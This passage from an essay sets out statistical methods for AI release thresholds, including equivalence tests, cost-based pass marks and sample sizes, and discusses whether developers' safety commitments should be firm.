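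| | 6 incidents in 10,000 | 434 incidents in 700,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate per 100,000 | 60 | 62 |
| Incidents forecast | 5 | 350 |
| Consistency test | Pass: 38% chance of 6 or more | Fail: 4.5 standard deviations too high |
| 90% interval for the rate | 26 to 118 | 57 to 67 |
| Equivalence test | Fail | Pass |

The observed rates are almost identical. With 10,000 conversations, the forecast passes the consistency test because there are too few data to contradict it, but the true rate could easily be above 100. With 700,000, the forecast is certainly a little too low, but also certainly within a factor of two of the true rate. Anyone deciding whether to rely on the forecast should prefer the equivalence test's results to those of the consistency test.

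Raman and colleagues let developers compare the threshold with either the average result or the upper end of the confidence interval. On the smaller sample, the average of 60 is below the threshold of 100, but the upper end of 118 is above it. The system would pass on very weak evidence if developers used the average, so the upper end is the better choice when errors have serious consequences.

For release, only the upper limit of 100 matters, since no patient suffers if the rate is below 25.

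### Derive the threshold from the costs

The usual 5 percent level takes no account of what an error would cost. Kaur derives a threshold that does. Let C be the cost of releasing an unsafe system divided by the cost of delaying a safe one. Let O₀ be the *prior odds*, the odds before the test that the system is unsafe. The test multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio

Λ = P(data if unsafe) / P(data if safe).

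Releasing the system risks the cost of a false acceptance, and holding it back risks the cost of a false rejection. Release has the lower expected cost if

P(unsafe) × cost of false acceptance ≤ P(safe) × cost of false rejection.

Dividing both sides by P(safe) and by the cost of false acceptance gives O₀Λ ≤ 1/C, so the company should release the system only if

Λ ≤ 1 / (C × O₀).

Suppose releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the prior odds are even. Then Λ must be 0.01 or less, so the data must be at least 100 times as probable if the system is safe as if it is unsafe. In the example, "unsafe" can mean 100 incidents per 100,000 conversations and "safe" can mean 50. By Kaur's calculation, 9,204 conversations without an incident would be enough. But a safe system would get through that many without an incident only about 1 percent of the time, so the test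 has to be longer and allow some incidents.

With k incidents in n conversations, the ratio is approximately

Λ = 2ᵏ × e^(−n/2000).

Each incident doubles the odds that the system is unsafe, and each conversation without one lowers them slightly. The table gives the resulting pass marks for a test of 50,000 conversations, assuming even prior odds.

| Cost ratio | Most incidents allowed | System at 50 per 100,000 passes | System at 100 per 100,000 passes |
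|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 99% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 32 | 93% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 29 | 82% | 0.09% |
| 1,000 | 26 | 63% | 0.01% |

An ordinary test at the 5 percent significance level against the limit of 100 would allow 38 incidents. That is more lenient than the rule for someone who thinks an unsafe release is no worse than a delay.

People will disagree about both the relative harm of the two errors and the prior odds, but a tenfold disagreement about either moves the pass mark by only three or four incidents. The regulator can publish its assumptions and let critics recalculate. Those few incidents matter much more in a small sample. Six incidents in 10,000 conversations give a Λ of 0.43, which reduces even odds to a 30 percent chance that the system is unsafe. That would justify release if the two errors were equally harmful, but not if releasing an unsafe system were 100 times as harmful as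 withholding a safe one.

The formula is too strict in large samples because it uses only two possible rates. With 700,000 conversations and a cost ratio of 100, it would allow 498 incidents, or 71 per 100,000. A system with a true rate of 80 per 100,000 would almost always fail, although that rate is within the limit. The regulator can instead use the formula to choose a confidence level and then test against the limit. In the 50,000-conversation test, a pass mark of 29 is the same as requiring the 99.9 percent upper confidence bound on the rate to be below 100. Applied to 700,000 conversations, that requirement allows about 619 incidents and passes the system with a rate of 80 about 99 percent of the time. The system with 434 incidents in the earlier example passes easily.

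### Choose a sample size that controls both errors

A strict pass mark on a small test protects the public by failing nearly every system. With 10,000 conversations and a cost ratio of 100, the formula allows no incidents, so a system at the forecast rate of 50 incidents per 100,000 conversations would pass less than 1 percent of the time. With 50,000 conversations, it would pass 82 percent of the time. With 80,000, the pass mark is 51 incidents, and the same system would pass about 96 percent of the time, while a system with twice the incident rate would pass about three times in 10,000.

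The regulator should therefore specify both the chance that an acceptable system passes and the chance that an unacceptable one does. If the company wants to stop testing early to save money, it needs a sequential test. It also needs more conversations if incidents come in clusters, and it must measure the grader's errors, because a larger sample does not remove them.

For some harms, no feasible sample is large enough. If releasing an unsafe system were a million times as bad as a delay, and the limit were one failure in 100,000, the formula would require about 2.8 million trials without a failure. A threshold for such a harm has to rely on something easier to observe, such as whether the system can complete the steps that come before the harm.

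### Score forecasts against a baseline

The equivalence test above uses a tolerance around the company's own forecast. If the company forecast 100 instead of 50, a factor-of-two tolerance would allow rates up to 200 instead of 100. The limit for release must therefore be based on the harm, not the forecast, and the forecast needs a separate test that rewards accuracy.

Suppose the previous version had 30 incidents per 100,000 conversations. Anyone could have forecast the same for the new one. On the larger sample, the company's forecast of 50 beats this baseline by

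434 × ln(50/30) − 700,000 × (0.00050 − 0.00030) ≈ 82

log-likelihood points. On the smaller sample its lead is only about 1.1 points, which is weak evidence. The company would have failed a consistency test on the larger sample, even though its forecast was much more useful than the obvious alternative.

Nolde and Ziegel explain why this kind of score gives the right incentive. For the most important quantities, including VaR, if two forecasts are both too low or both too high, the one closer to the truth has the better expected score. An ideal forecast that uses more information also scores at least as well on average as one that uses less. Consistency tests don't guarantee either of these properties. The company could still win this comparison with a system that is over the limit, so a good score should make its next forecast more credible but not affect the release decision.

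### Match the response to the evidence

A single cutoff would pass a model with 29 incidents and fail one with 30, even though the results are almost the same. Bank supervisors avoid this problem by sorting results into zones, and the same approach works here. In the 50,000-conversation test, the regulator might allow full release for 29 incidents or fewer and forbid release for 63 or more, since 63 incidents are good evidence that the rate is above the limit. For results in between, it might allow a limited release while the company collects more data.

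A system at 50 per 100,000 would get full release 82 percent of the time and limited release otherwise. A system at 100 would get limited release about 96 percent of the time, and one at 200 would almost always fail. If limited release means 1 million conversations a month instead of 10 million, even a system at 200 would send only about two people a month to hospital.

Many results would fall in the middle zone. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings or that they could not rule out that a threshold had been crossed. Raman and colleagues recommend a larger sample whenever the confidence interval includes the threshold. This rule needs a deadline and a default outcome, or a developer could stay in the middle zone indefinitely.

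Anterola and colleagues propose a series of thresholds for hacking ability, one at each major step up in what a system can do. The lowest, which triggers enhanced safeguards, uses a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A system reaches it if the lower end of the confidence interval for its success rate is above zero, with the number of trials and the computing budget fixed in advance. A single success puts the lower end above zero, so one lucky attempt can decide the result, which the researchers chose this rule to prevent. A system that succeeds in 5 percent of attempts would reach the threshold in 40 percent of tests with ten trials and 92 percent of tests with fifty.

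Small samples can also make a success rate look lower than it is. The paper puts Claude Opus 4.6's success rate below 5 percent because it failed all ten trials, but a system with a 26 percent success rate would fail all ten one time in 20. Setting the limit above zero and running enough trials to test it would fix both problems.

### Should thresholds be firm?

A developer can follow all seven steps and still ignore the result. One reason to commit in advance is that people plan around a threshold they can predict. Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 revision of its scaling policy, gives good evidence of this in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Making a system resist attempts to extract information about weapons required work from many teams with other priorities. He believes Anthropic would not have reached its current level of resistance without something very much like the policy.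 His view is persuasive because he argues against the old policy's firmest commitments.

Firm thresholds are also harder to abandon under commercial pressure. GovAI notes that Anthropic's promise to pause meant its reputation would suffer more if it released a system without adequate safeguards. An actual pause would have been a credible signal that the company thought the danger was serious. If the harm is irreversible, it may be impossible to correct a lenient decision later. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* praised an earlier version of Anthropic's policy for tying concrete test results to concrete actions, early enough that the probability of acting before an irreversible catastrophe was "well over 90%".

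Thresholds can also keep companies from competing by lowering their safety standards. Anterola and colleagues argue that if one company adopts weak or unverifiable triggers, others will feel pressure to match it. A common minimum would reduce that pressure, and companies could still set stricter thresholds.

Karnofsky mainly objects that heavy penalties distort judgement. If Anthropic had declared that a system had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down, which he thought would bring the public little benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, but he expects risk reports to be more honest when their conclusions don't trigger a self-imposed penalty. He also warns that staff who find a requirement unreasonable may satisfy its wording and neglect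 its purpose.

A pass-fail threshold can also hide uncertainty about the risk. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its systems pass most quick tests but this is not strong evidence that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to help settle the question, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful systems were available by the time the trial ended.

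In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic replied that a company has not committed to pausing under some condition if it can change the commitment at any time. Another said that many people had relied on the promise, even in career decisions, though Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples. GovAI was also unhappy at first about the lost commitment, but later concluded that admitting the constraint was better than leaving in place a promise the company would not keep.

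The pressure Karnofsky describes is a good reason not to let a company judge its own results when failing would hurt it badly, but a weaker reason to remove the threshold. Drug makers also lose a great deal when a product fails, so regulators examine the data themselves. Karnofsky thinks the best targets are ambitious but achievable, as the one for resisting misuse turned out to be. His experience suggests that a voluntary threshold can work in such cases. The higher thresholds required security that he thought no company could reach in time without stopping development. A threshold that could force a company to stop development needs an outside judge and has to apply to competitors as well.

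### Can a regulator diagnose without rejecting?

"Diagnose, do not reject" is not enough as a rule for release. Earthquake researchers can report a low p-value and keep the model in the experiment while they investigate it, but a regulator has to decide whether a system is on the market during the investigation.

It still works well for forecasts. The 434 incidents are 24 percent more than the company predicted, a difference far too large to be chance, and the company should find out why. Perhaps the simulation left out a group of users, and the same omission would cause a much larger error for the next system. The regulator can require an explanation while the system stays in use, since the incident rate is well below the limit. If the investigation finds that the grader has been missing incidents, the regulator should repeat the release test with corrected counts.

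### How a tolerance can excuse a real failure

A company that sees 6 incidents in 10,000 conversations could pass the equivalence test by deciding afterwards that a factor of 2.5 is close enough. Fixing the tolerance in advance prevents this, but only if the company doesn't already know roughly what the data will look like.

A tolerance can also be too wide from the start. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) tested whether an evaluation method would report a signal where none existed. The method reported no false signals in 20 cases, which put the 95 percent upper limit on its false-signal rate at 13.9 percent. Because the tolerance was 20 percent, the result was labeled "SAFETY CONFIRMED". The paper explains that the label does not mean the method never reports false signals, but a reader who saw only the label could easily think it does.

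Noisy measurements can also tempt evaluators to loosen a threshold. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) compared the toxicity of AI systems' replies, both on average and among the worst cases, and doubled the tolerance for the worst cases because estimates of them vary more. A looser tolerance makes it easier to get a result, but the worst replies probably do the most harm, so a regulator would want the tighter tolerance there and should pay for a larger sample.

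One safeguard is to publish the smallest tolerance at which the system or forecast would have passed. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of whether language models can report on their own computation, does this so that its authors cannot influence the result by choosing a convenient margin. In the incident example, the smallest factor is 1.34 for the larger sample and 2.4 for the smaller one. A reader who thinks a factor of two is too generous can see that the larger sample would also pass at 1.5. The regulator still needs its own limit to make a decision.

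The reference point matters as much as the width. Raman and colleagues call comparison with systems already released a "slippery slope". If each version is allowed twice the incident rate of the last, the chat service can go from five hospital admissions a month to 40 in three releases without failing a test. The regulator should therefore keep testing every version against the original limit of ten.
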